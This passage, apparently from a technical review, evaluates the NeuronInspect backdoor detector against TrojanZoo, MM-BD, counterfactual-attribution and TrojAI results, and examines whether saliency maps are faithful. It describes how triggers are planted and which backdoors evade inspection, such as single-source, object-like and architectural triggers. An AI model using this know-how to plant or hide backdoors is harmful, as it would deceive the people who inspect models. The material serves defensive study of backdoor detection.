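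| All three, with persistence measured by structural similarity | 1.79 | none |

In the ablation, two of the three features found nothing on their own, and the third wrongly flagged two other classes along with the target. These results don't support Huang and colleagues' statement elsewhere in the paper that each feature finds the target by itself "in most cases", with occasional false alarms. The combined index of 4.03 matches the figure for one of the 20 traffic-sign settings (an 8×8 patch in the bottom right corner), so the ablation table seems to come from a single model. The features may have done better separately on other models, but these are the only separate figures reported.

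A class that is a little low on all three features will stand out in their sum, even if each feature alone separates it poorly from the other classes. Classes 12 and 26 were low on persistence but presumably ordinary on the other two features, so their sums would have been closer to those of the other classes.

There is a limit to how far this should go, however. Suppose that the 1.73 and 1.36 are class 20's own scores, and that the features vary independently from class to class and are roughly normally distributed. Even the best choice of weights would then be expected to give an index of about

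$$\sqrt{1.73^2 + 1.36^2 + 2.90^2} \approx 3.6$$

The reported 4.03 is a little higher. With one model and 43 classes, the difference could easily be chance, but we would also expect it if the weights happened to suit this model particularly well.

In the last two rows, Huang and colleagues kept all three features and changed only how they compared maps from different images. One change added a false alarm, and the other made the method miss the backdoor. Detection therefore appears to depend mostly on persistence, at least on traffic signs, and the printed formula for persistence is wrong for an odd number of images.

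### A test on eight attacks

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, an open-source platform for running backdoor attacks and defences against each other under the same conditions. In the paper's 2022 revision, they trained ten poisoned models for each of eight attacks and inspected them with NeuronInspect, Neural Cleanse, ABS and two other methods: DeepInspect, which uses a generative network to propose triggers, and TABOR, which adds constraints to Neural Cleanse's search.

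The trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch. Pang and colleagues don't name the dataset beside these results, but it was very probably CIFAR-10, which they use for most of their main experiments. Its images are 32×32 pixels, the same size as the traffic-sign images, and fall into ten classes such as cats and aeroplanes. In the platform's tests without any defence, the triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

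The figures below are the average anomaly index of the true target class.

| Attack | NeuronInspect | DeepInspect | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a fixed patch | 1.28 | 0.54 | 3.08 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN: a patch designed to excite rarely used neurons | 0.59 | 0.46 | 2.69 | 2.49 | 4.16 |
| Reflection: a trigger resembling a reflection in glass | 0.78 | 0.39 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 4.10 |
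| Targeted: a patch in a random position | 1.11 | 0.29 | 2.44 | 2.15 | 15.55 |
| Latent: a backdoor built to survive further training | 0.86 | 0.21 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.88 |
| Embarrassingly Simple: a small extra network that overrides the original | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.89 | – |
| Adversarial Embedding: training that hides the trigger's internal traces | 0.41 | 0.76 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 8.45 |
| Input-Model Co-optimization: trigger and model designed together | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.15 |

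NeuronInspect's average never reached 2. Neural Cleanse and TABOR passed 2 on six attacks, and ABS passed 2 on all seven attacks it could be run on.

These are averages, so some individual models may have reached the threshold of 2. For the latent backdoor, Pang and colleagues give a spread of ±0.87 around NeuronInspect's 0.86, so one or two of the ten models could have reached it. For BadNets the spread is ±0.21 around 1.28, so a score of 2 would be very unusual. The BadNets result is the most damaging because Huang and colleagues used the same kind of attack and reported an index of 6.22 on MNIST for a patch of the same size.

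Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to catch the target classes would also flag ordinary classes in practically every model, clean or poisoned. By the definition of the MAD, half of the classes in any model have an index of 1 or more (0.67 or more with the factor of 1.4826). NeuronInspect's averages for the target class range from 0.41 to 1.28, about what one would get by picking a class at random. Its actual performance may be slightly worse, because Pang and colleagues define the index by distance from the median in either direction, while NeuronInspect counts only unusually low scores.

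TrojanZoo doesn't resolve the question of false alarms either. Pang and colleagues say they would measure these by the largest index in a clean model, and the caption of their results table mentions clean models, but the table has no column for them.

NeuronInspect was still much faster, taking about 46 seconds per model, compared with 410 for DeepInspect, 1,800 for Neural Cleanse, 1,900 for ABS and 4,200 for TABOR. It was roughly 39 times as fast as Neural Cleanse, a larger speedup than Huang and colleagues had reported.

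### Did TrojanZoo give the method a fair trial?

Pang and colleagues used the defaults of TrojanVision, the platform's code library, instead of either original set of weights. The defaults are weights of 0.00001 each for sparseness and smoothness and 1 for persistence, with a threshold of 0.

These weights would make sense for maps with pixel values in the thousands or millions. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the sparseness of a 32×32 map is at most 1,024, which multiplying by 0.00001 reduces to about 0.01, while a single pixel of difference in persistence adds 1. The other two features would then barely affect the result, and TrojanZoo would in effect have tested persistence alone.

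Even so, the weights can't easily explain the whole failure. In the ablation on traffic signs, persistence alone still gave 2.90 and flagged the target, along with two wrong classes. If losing sparseness and smoothness were the only problem, TrojanZoo's results for BadNets should look similar, with the target flagged along with some wrong classes.

The threshold of 0 may have done more harm. It sets every positive pixel to one, however faint, so a map with a bright spot over the trigger and faint values elsewhere becomes almost all ones, and the spot is lost before the maps are compared. If the maps keep their negative values, the zeros and ones record only the sign of each pixel, which could change from image to image in areas that hardly matter. Huang and colleagues don't give their threshold, but they presumably chose one that kept the bright areas and dropped the rest.

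The network could also be a cause. Pang and colleagues probably used ResNet-18 for this comparison, as they did for most of their datasets. The standard ResNet-18 has one max-pooling layer, but versions for images this small often omit it. Without max-pooling, a rectified map doesn't depend on the image, so with an even number of photographs, persistence, the feature with nearly all the weight, would be exactly 0 for every class and couldn't help tell them apart. This explanation only works if TrojanVision applies the rectified rule and the network had no max-pooling, and the published description doesn't confirm either.

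The implementation may also have been sound, and the method may just not work well on CIFAR-10. Traffic signs are flat, standardised and centred in the picture, so the maps of ordinary signs might look alike and make a poisoned class stand out. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary far more, and their maps might too. DeepInspect did even worse than NeuronInspect on seven of the eight attacks, which could mean that both methods had been tested too narrowly before, or that TrojanZoo's settings put both at a disadvantage.

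Running TrojanVision on traffic signs with a higher threshold and rebalanced weights would distinguish between these possibilities with fairly little work. Until then, TrojanZoo is good evidence that NeuronInspect fails with the settings it tested, but weaker evidence against the idea behind the method. Even if the settings caused the failure, a method that needs the right weights and threshold for each dataset is hard for an inspector to trust on a model of unknown history.

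### Later comparisons

Newer comparisons tend to leave out NeuronInspect, and there seem to be no tests of it from 2025 or 2026. They do include the methods that beat it in TrojanZoo, which have performed poorly. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compared detectors on five image datasets. For backdoors with a single target class, Neural Cleanse classified 55.0% of models correctly on average and ABS 63.1%. Guessing would give 50% if half of the models were clean. On MNIST and GTSRB, the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, Neural Cleanse classified 54.3% and 62.8% correctly. The paper's own method averaged 90.7%.

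Such figures depend heavily on the attack and the network. In TrojanZoo, Neural Cleanse had an average index of 2.48 against the reflection attack, above the threshold. In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, it caught three of ten models with that attack and all ten with BadNets. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found Neural Cleanse ineffective on complex models with deep networks such as ResNet-101, and proved that it can't work on models with only two classes. With 11% of the training data poisoned, ABS missed a backdoor that worked almost every time. Neural Cleanse was still the most robust of the three inspection methods in that re-evaluation.

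## Whether a backdoor shows when no trigger is present

NeuronInspect works only if a poisoned model handles clean inputs differently than a clean model does. If it doesn't, no choice of weights or threshold can make the method work, and that alone would explain TrojanZoo's poor results. Any difference would have to be in how the network arrives at its labels, or in its scores for the classes it doesn't predict, rather than in the labels themselves, because the poisoned networks in *BadNets* classified clean images about as accurately as clean networks did.

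There is good reason to expect a backdoor to show even on clean pictures, because the network applies the same weights to every picture, including those that encode what it learned about the trigger. The trigger is also unusually easy to learn, since a stamped patch has the same pixels in the same place every time, whereas a speed-limit sign varies in distance and lighting. The network may well end up with a few neurons, connected to one fixed region of the image, that strongly raise the target class's score.

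There is reason to doubt this because training doesn't require those neurons to activate on a clean image. They may stay inactive, like the corner-pixel neuron that shows up under the rectified rule but not in a plain gradient.

### A comparison that needs the trigger

One small experiment in TrojanZoo seems at first to settle the matter. Pang and colleagues took one clean and one poisoned network and 100 pairs of images, each pair being a clean image and the same image with the trigger. They made Grad-CAM heat maps, the coarse kind that SentiNet uses, for the image's original class and for the target class. They then measured how far the two maps in each pair differed, using the L1 distance divided by the size of the image:

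| | Map for the original class | Map for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean network | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Poisoned network | 0.63% | 8.52% |

Adding the trigger changed the target's map 71 times as much in the poisoned network as in the clean one. Pang and colleagues conclude that explanations look promising as a defence. That is reasonable for a run-time filter, which will eventually receive images with the trigger. But an inspector has only the clean image from each pair, so they can't calculate any of these figures.

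The result may even count slightly against NeuronInspect, which works only if the target's map highlights the trigger's location before the trigger is there. If the map did highlight that spot, stamping the trigger on it should change the map fairly little. We would expect a large change if the bright spot appeared only with the trigger. However, Grad-CAM relies on activations in a late layer, so it can't show neurons that are off, and rectified maps may behave differently.

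An inspector would need to compare the target class's maps with those of the other classes on images without the trigger. Pang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they ran NeuronInspect, and the target class did not stand out.

### Exciting the suspect neurons

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, looked for the trace among the network's neurons instead of among the pixels. They worked at SRI International, whose team took part in TrojAI. Their method needs the weights and a few labelled clean images, and it examines the penultimate layer, the one that feeds directly into the class scores:

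$$S_c = \sum_i w_{c,i}\, z_i + b_c$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{c,i}$ is its weight towards class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. A neuron's attribution is the part of a score that it accounts for. Under gradient times activation, the simpler of the two attribution methods in the paper, this is $w_{c,i}\, z_i$. Sikka and colleagues call the attribution counterfactual because they calculate it for classes that the network did not choose. On a clean stop sign, for example, they would calculate how much each neuron contributes to the score for "speed limit". They average the attributions over the clean images and rank the neurons separately for each class.

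A neuron that is off has $z_i = 0$, so its attribution is 0 however large its weight. The method can therefore find the trigger's neurons only if they are partly on when the trigger is absent. Sikka and colleagues argue that these neurons, which they call "ghost neurons", are partly on because they also respond to ordinary features of a class. In a poisoned network they use as an illustration, the neurons with high attributions on triggered images also have high attributions on clean ones.

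They also prove that, for the last layer of a two-class network, training a trigger to survive small distortions concentrates its influence in a few features. The distortions act like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives the less useful weights towards 0. The theorem doesn't imply that the remaining features are active on clean images, a claim they base on observation instead.

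The next step is to force the highest-ranked neurons to twice the largest activation in the layer, a few at a time, and record the accuracy on clean images. If these neurons carry the trigger, exciting a handful of them is somewhat like stamping the trigger on every image, so accuracy drops sharply. In a clean network, it falls more gradually.

Repeating this for every class gives one accuracy curve per class. Another neural network takes all the curves, in any order and for any number of classes, and predicts whether the model is poisoned. This network has to learn from examples, so Sikka and colleagues used 80% of the models in each set for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They repeated this over five random splits.

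The tests covered four sets of image classifiers, half of them poisoned. The figures below are AUCs, where an AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cassandra, one of the rival methods, looks for small changes that disrupt a model's answers on many images at once.

| Set | Models | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
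|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 810 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,008 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The TrojAI models classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. Round 1 had three network designs, five classes per model and only polygon triggers. Round 2 had 23 designs, up to 25 classes and both polygon and photo-filter triggers. Round 3 was similar, but its makers also trained the models to resist small malicious changes to their inputs. According to an undated summary of another version of the work, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs using counterfactual attributions*, the method outperformed methods based on adversarial attacks by 5.8 percentage points and trigger reconstruction by 23.5% on four TrojAI benchmarks.

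So clean images revealed a great deal about the backdoors in the simpler sets and a moderate amount in the others. But the detector learned from hundreds of labelled models from the same source, whereas an inspector in the NeuronInspect setting has one model and no examples. The results don't show that an inspector with a single unfamiliar model could extract the same information.

### Gradients in a game-playing agent

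The best results from clean inputs come from outside image classification. A reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose actions by trial and reward, and its inputs are the states it encounters, such as its surroundings in a simulated world. An SRI detector that Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI final report takes ordinary states without the trigger and calculates the agent's Jacobian, a table of derivatives:

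$$J_{a,i} = \frac{\partial S_a}{\partial s_i}$$

Each entry is a gradient like those in a plain heat map, but with respect to a number $s_i$ in the description of the state instead of a pixel. The outputs $S_a$ are the scores for the possible actions and the agent's estimate of how good its situation is. NeuronInspect reduces its maps to three sums. The SRI detector instead gives a classifier all the derivatives for a batch of states, along with a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions. The classifier is trained on agents known to be clean or poisoned, and the order of the states does not affect its output.

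The AUC was 99% on a TrojAI set in which agents move through a world containing lava, when the detector sampled enough clean states from long episodes. It was 98% on a second set with randomised versions of that world, without any retuning. The report's results table lists 1.00 for both sets, perhaps from other submissions. The report doesn't give the number of agents alongside the 99% and 98% figures, but elsewhere it lists 238 and 222 models for two reinforcement-learning rounds that are probably the same sets.

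This is strong evidence that gradients on clean inputs can expose a backdoor, but it may not carry over to photographs. Reese and colleagues attribute the result to the poisoned agent's distorted estimate of which states are good or bad. In their example, a clean agent standing near lava shows negative attributions that keep it from stepping in, and the poisoned agent shows none. The ordinary state in this example already contains the danger that the attacker wants the agent to ignore, whereas a clean picture of a stop sign contains nothing comparable.

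### Searching for the largest margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, dispense with clean inputs altogether. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the work on Neural Cleanse.) Their method, also called MM-BD, starts from random noise and searches for the image on which each class wins by the widest margin. For class $c$ it looks for

$$r_c = \max_{x}\left[S_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} S_k(x)\right]$$

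where $x$ can be any image with valid pixel values. The search repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the margin. It runs from 30 random starting images per class and keeps the best result.

Wang and colleagues expect the target class to reach an unusually large margin. Ordinary features vary from picture to picture, but the trigger recurs in every poisoned one, so the network overfits to it. The target's score goes up too far and the others go down. They support this with a short argument for a linear model, in which each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w_c^{T}x$. Suppose training leaves every example with a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. A clean image $x_s$ from class $s$ and the same image with an added trigger $v$, now labelled $t$, then satisfy

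$$w_s^{T}x_s - w_t^{T}x_s \ge \tau, \qquad w_t^{T}(x_s+v) - w_s^{T}(x_s+v) \ge \tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$w_t^{T}v - w_s^{T}v \ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the original class's lead and then give the target class an equal lead. If the required margin is 3, the trigger must shift the difference between the two classes' scores by at least 6.

The argument is incomplete because it sets a minimum for the target but no maximum for the other classes, whose largest margins could also be well above $2\tau$. It also compares the target only with classes whose images the attacker poisoned. For both reasons, the main evidence for the method comes from experiments.

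To reach a verdict, MM-BD sets aside the largest of the $K$ margins and fits a probability distribution (a gamma distribution, in the experiments) to the rest. If $H_0(r_{\max})$ is the share of that distribution below the largest margin, the p-value is

$$1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The method reports a backdoor if this value is below 0.05, and names the class with the largest margin as the target. The exponent is needed because the largest of many values will be fairly large even without a backdoor. With ten classes, the largest margin must exceed 99.4% of the fitted distribution, and with 43 classes, about 99.9%. Unlike the two SRI detectors, this rule needs no example models.

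On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean networks and 30 backdoored networks for each of ten attacks. A detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target class. "Source classes" are the classes whose images the trigger is meant to make the network classify as the target.

| Trigger | Detected, one source class | Detected, all other classes as sources |
|---|---|---|
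| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| One altered pixel | 83.3% | 100% |
| *BadNets* patch | 90.0% | 100% |
| Patch of a single colour | 76.7% | 100% |
| Blended noisy patch | 86.7% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse did better than MM-BD on the two ordinary patches with one source class, catching 93.3% and 90.0% of poisoned networks. But it wrongly flagged 13 of the 30 clean networks, while MM-BD flagged four. Across this and three other datasets, MM-BD cleared 93 of 100 clean networks, so its false-alarm rate was 7%, close to the 5% implied by its threshold. On traffic signs, it detected 73.3% to 100% of poisoned networks, depending on the trigger, and took about 37 seconds per network.

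Wang and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, but the tests are much broader than those of NeuronInspect. They kept MM-BD's threshold the same throughout, while choosing the best thresholds for the rival methods. In a further test, they used differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example and shrinks every class's margin. MM-BD still detected all five poisoned networks.

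A detector can therefore work quite well without the trigger. However, this supports a weaker premise than NeuronInspect needs. The search can turn the noise into something that resembles the trigger, so it can activate neurons that are inactive on every clean image. Its success shows that the backdoor left a trace in the network, but gives little evidence about whether that trace would appear in a heat map of a clean photograph.

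### Where the trace weakens

The methods above do best when a small pattern works on every class. Sikka and colleagues divided the TrojAI round 2 models into groups to see how much detection depended on the attacker's choices. The AUC was 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for photo filters, which change the whole image. They suggest that a trigger spread over the image is harder to trace to particular neurons.

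Wang and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to disable backdoors by capping how strongly each neuron could fire, using 20 clean images per class to set the limits. With all classes as sources, this cut the success rate of the *BadNets* patch from 99.9% to 1.8%, but the chessboard still worked 99.5% of the time. The chessboard produced activations only slightly larger than those on clean images. MM-BD still detected most of the chessboard networks, so a backdoor that barely changes individual neurons' activations can be detectable from the margins.

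Some attacks generate a different trigger for each image. NIST's caveat that inspection methods generally assume a fixed pattern matters most for these attacks. The caveat plainly applies to NeuronInspect's persistence feature, but MM-BD does not assume a fixed pattern. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected eight of ten networks backdoored with an attack whose pattern for one image is meant not to work on another, and all ten backdoored with an attack that slightly warps the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the triggers sharing features inside the network even though their pixels differ.

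A trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a pair of glasses. A network may need to recognise glasses anyway, so neurons that respond to them are not suspicious in themselves, and glasses don't always appear in the same part of a photograph. Wang and colleagues mention attacks with objects that fit naturally into a scene, but none of their image experiments tests one directly. Their closest test used point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. The trigger was a small group of added points that could pass for a real object, like a ball in a pedestrian's hand. MM-BD caught seven of ten poisoned models and wrongly flagged two of ten clean ones. It judged all 20 models correctly in another test, where the trigger was a short pattern inserted into recordings of spoken commands.

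Restricting the trigger to one source class seems to hide it especially well. The AUC of counterfactual attributions was 0.95 when the trigger worked on all classes, 0.63 when it worked on two and 0.55 when it worked on one, which is barely better than guessing. If a sticker should affect only stop signs, the network has to combine evidence of the sticker with evidence of a stop sign, so clean pictures of anything else provide little sign of the backdoor. MM-BD's average accuracy over the five triggers also fell with one source class, but much less, from 98% to about 85%.

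Weaker backdoors are harder to detect. In round 2, Sikka and colleagues got an AUC of 0.78 for models with a poisoning rate of at least 0.29 (presumably 29% of the relevant training images) and 0.62 for models with lower rates. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of a "clean-label" attack, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. MM-BD found one of ten backdoors when the trigger worked 11% of the time, six when it worked 65% of the time, eight at 88% and all ten at 94%. This is somewhat reassuring, because the backdoors it missed most often are also the least reliable for the attacker.

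The premise that a backdoor shows without its trigger fails most clearly when the backdoor is in the architecture, as in the Embarrassingly Simple attack. This attack adds a module and leaves the original network unchanged, so any trace of the trigger in that network's weights would be a coincidence. That fits the low scores against this attack in TrojanZoo. Simple checks may still work where heat maps have nothing to detect. Pang and colleagues point out that comparing the network's structure with its specification can reveal the extra module, and that slight changes to the input tend to break the module because it has to recognise the trigger precisely.

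### What makes one backdoor easier to detect than another

Indiana University's team in TrojAI developed a theory that helps explain this pattern. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the theory compares two probability distributions over inputs and their labels, one for the ordinary task and one for what the poisoned model has learned. It uses the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to the same event. The team argues that a backdoor is easier to detect when this distance is larger.

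The analysis begins with an ideal backdoor, where the poisoned model's outputs differ from a clean model's only on inputs with the trigger. The limits on the distance then depend on the share of inputs on which adding the trigger would set off the backdoor and on how rare the trigger is in ordinary data. They also depend on how much the poisoned model overestimates the frequency of triggered inputs, because its training data contained so many, and on how far its outputs on those inputs differ from a clean model's.

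This fits the single-source results. If the trigger works on only one of ten equally common classes, the first factor is about a tenth of what it would be for a trigger that works on all of them, and the upper limit on the distance shrinks roughly in proportion. Similarly, a backdoor is harder to detect when its trigger is an ordinary object rather than a strange patch, because pictures containing the object are already part of the normal task. A trigger that still works when slightly distorted lets more inputs set off the backdoor, so making the trigger more reliable also tends to make the backdoor easier to detect.

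In practice, a poisoned model may also give different outputs on some inputs without the trigger. The Indiana team calls these side-effect inputs, and they increase the distance. An inspector with clean images might hope to find them, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a backdoor has any, and in the ideal case it has none. A large distance also doesn't mean that a particular detector will find the backdoor, because the distance could come from the model's behaviour on triggered inputs while its heat maps on clean photographs look normal.

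An attacker who knows how a detector works can often weaken the trace the detector looks for, as Pang and colleagues found for several kinds of defence. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test.

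## Whether a heat map shows what the model relies on

Even if a poisoned model handles clean images differently from a clean model, NeuronInspect can detect the difference only if it affects the heat maps. A heat map can leave out much of what happens inside a network.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model arrives at its output. One common check is to cover the pixels with the highest values on the map and see whether the model's answer changes. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, without being faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, so it can't explain any classifier. Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the paper's heat maps for Inception v3, a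 large network that classifies photographs. Someone who sees the outline of a bird light up might conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline, but the edge detector would have highlighted the same outline.

NeuronInspect needs a heat map of a clean image to show where the network would respond to a trigger if one were present. But if the neurons that respond to the trigger are off, the network does not use that location on a clean stop sign, so a map that is faithful to its output on that image should leave the location dark. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to get a map from a clean image that points to the trigger, and they changed the backward pass to address this.

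### Small changes and large ones

A function of one variable shows why the plain gradient isn't enough. Let $x$ be the brightness of a corner pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and suppose that the target class's score depends on it as follows:

$$S(x) = \frac{10}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.7)}}$$

The score stays close to 0 until the pixel is about half bright, rises steeply around 0.7 and levels off near 10.

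| Brightness $x$ | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean image) | 0.000008 | 0.00017 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 (trigger present) | 9.98 | 0.49 |

On a clean image, fully brightening the pixel adds almost 10 to the score, about 60,000 times the 0.00017 implied by the gradient.

The gradient is also small (0.49) when the trigger is present, because the curve has levelled off, even though the pixel accounts for nearly the whole score of 9.98. Researchers call this saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists it as a reason gradient maps miss important features.

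The usual remedies for saturation don't help an inspector. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which is 0 for a black pixel. Another, integrated gradients, averages each pixel's gradient along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies that average by the difference in the pixel's brightness between the two images. If the corner is black in both, the difference is 0, so the corner gets 0 on the map, while the plain gradient gave it 0.00017. A white baseline would cross the steep part of the curve, but it would mainly help with white triggers. In general, an explanation based on large changes requires someone to choose the changes, and choosing the right one without knowing the trigger is the search problem that trigger reconstruction tries to solve.

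### Maps that hardly change with the class

Rectified saliency gets around the flat part of the curve by passing signals through neurons that are off. It appears to be the deconvnet rule, which several groups have studied closely because its maps look clear.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared it with the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. They used a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, to make maps for the network's top class and for several classes picked at random. The plain gradient maps were noisy but changed greatly from class to class. The other two methods gave much cleaner maps that stayed almost the same for every class.

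Their explanation starts with a simple network whose weights are random. Take a small patch $x$ of the image and a layer of filters, each with a list of weights $w_i$, followed by a ReLU. The score for class $k$ adds up the filters' outputs, multiplied by weights $V_{ik}$. Leaving out the scaling, guided backpropagation gives the patch the map

$$M_k = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0} \max(0, V_{ik})\, w_i$$

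The sum includes only the filters that are on, those with $w_i \cdot x > 0$. These filters vary in direction, but on average they lean towards $x$. Because the rule also removes negative values of $V_{ik}$, no filter is subtracted, so the shared lean adds up while the rest averages out, leaving something close to the patch itself. A different class gives the filters different multipliers, but the sum still leans towards $x$, so the map is nearly the same. With the plain gradient, the positive and negative $V_{ik}$ cancel the shared lean and leave noise that depends on the class. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer needs on the order of a thousand three-by-three colour filters to recover the patch to within an error of 0.1.

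The deconvnet rule also includes the filters that are off, so in this simple network its maps are noise, like those of the plain gradient. With max-pooling, the signal usually goes back to a position where the filter is on, so the deconvnet rule behaves much like guided backpropagation and mostly reproduces the input image. The proofs assume random weights, but the comparison on the trained VGG-16 gave the same result.

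Adebayo and colleagues tested explanation methods by replacing Inception v3's trained weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. The network soon could no longer classify images, so a faithful map should have changed. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation maps showed no change at any stage. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. On a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit, although this network had learned no true relationship between digits and labels.

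They didn't test the deconvnet rule, but Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) did in *When Explanations Lie*. They also found a bug in the earlier code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, guided backpropagation still failed when they randomised the last layer, and so did the deconvnet rule. On 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity index on which 1 means identical. The methods that had failed the randomisation test scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 replication, likewise found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

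Sixt and colleagues prove that some methods must behave this way in deep networks. These methods keep only positive contributions at every layer, which amounts to multiplying by a series of matrices with no negative entries. Each multiplication narrows the range of directions the result can take, until the maps for different classes differ only in brightness. In one example, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable. The proof doesn't cover rectified saliency, which keeps the negative weights in each layer and removes only negative signals at the ReLUs. The evidence that rectified saliency behaves this way comes from the experiments and from Nie and colleagues' analysis.

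Rectified maps may also locate small areas poorly. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that deconvnet maps accurately reproduce the boundaries and shapes in a picture but are less localised than plain gradient maps. That is a drawback for NeuronInspect, which uses sparseness and smoothness features to detect a compact spot.

### Do the sanity checks prove too much?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends these methods and argues that other factors can confound the randomisation test. If a bird is the only object in a photograph, for instance, maps for two very different networks may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. On tasks designed to avoid this problem, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

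Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a more recent theory in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They studied guided backpropagation and three related methods, though not the deconvnet rule, and measured how closely each map matched the input image. They argue that these maps show the input information the network uses, not how much each pixel matters. Randomising the weights leaves the match between map and image largely intact, so the maps barely change.

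Other kinds of damage do change the maps. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a linear layer, the maps lost much of their content. With random weights, the maps reproduced the whole picture, but with trained weights they kept the edges of the bird and lost background details such as leaves and branches. So these maps contain some information about what a network has learned.

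This is only mildly encouraging for an inspector. Removing nearly all of a layer's inputs is a much bigger change than planting a backdoor, which has to leave the network's performance on normal inputs intact. And if the maps show information from the input, they can't show a trigger when the image is clean.

### What near-identical maps would do to NeuronInspect

NeuronInspect compares classes, so maps that barely depend on the class could cause serious trouble. They wouldn't necessarily lower the anomaly index, however. Suppose that seven classes have these combined scores:

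49.90, 50.00, 50.01, 50.02, 50.03, 50.04, 50.05

The median is 50.02 and the MAD is 0.02. The first class is 0.12 below the median, so its index is 6, well above the threshold of 2, even though its score differs from the median by only about a quarter of one percent. Subtracting the median removes what the maps have in common, and dividing by the MAD magnifies the remaining differences. NeuronInspect will find the target class if those differences come from the backdoor, but if they come from some accident of training, it will flag a class that is not the target with an equally high index.

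Persistence would be affected most, because a faint difference between classes is lost unless it moves a pixel across the threshold. Maps that reproduce the input image would also change from one photograph to the next for every class, including the target. In Huang and colleagues' ablation, persistence was the only feature that flagged the target by itself.

The tests of class sensitivity compare maps after scaling them to a common range, so they don't rule out that two classes have maps with the same shape but very different brightness. But without scaling, a trigger might make the target's map brighter, since the rectified rule adds a strong signal at the trigger's location. The target's sparseness score would then rise, and NeuronInspect flags only low scores. Dividing each map by its brightest pixel could correct this, because a bright trigger would then make the rest of the map dimmer.

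Max-pooling doesn't necessarily hide the trigger either. If a filter that detects the trigger is off at all the neighbouring positions being compared, its outputs tie at 0, and the backward pass typically still sends the signal to one of those positions. The map could therefore highlight the trigger's location while mostly reproducing the input image. Nie and colleagues mention that max-pooling can select a filter that is off, and they suggest this might explain the odd textures in deconvnet maps.

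It is unclear how much of this happened in the original experiments. Huang and colleagues show sample heat maps from a poisoned traffic-sign network in which the target's map looks different from the others, so the maps probably depended at least partly on class. Their networks were also much smaller than VGG-16 or Inception v3. A randomisation test would help settle this. If NeuronInspect still flagged class 20 after the last layer's weights were randomised, the result couldn't depend on what that layer had learned about class 20.

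### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can test explanations more directly by planting a flaw, so that they know what a faithful map should show. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) starts with models that have learned the intended task, then adds a distraction to the test data. In the image version, every test image with the label 1 gets a bright pixel in the top left corner. In the text version, 95% of the sentences with that label get an irrelevant word, such as "peach". The models didn't learn to use the pixel or the word, so a faithful explanation should give it little weight. An explanation that gave it more would be a false alarm for an inspector. The paper's proposed correction reduced the measured distortion for every explanation method and dataset, which implies that there was some distortion in every case.

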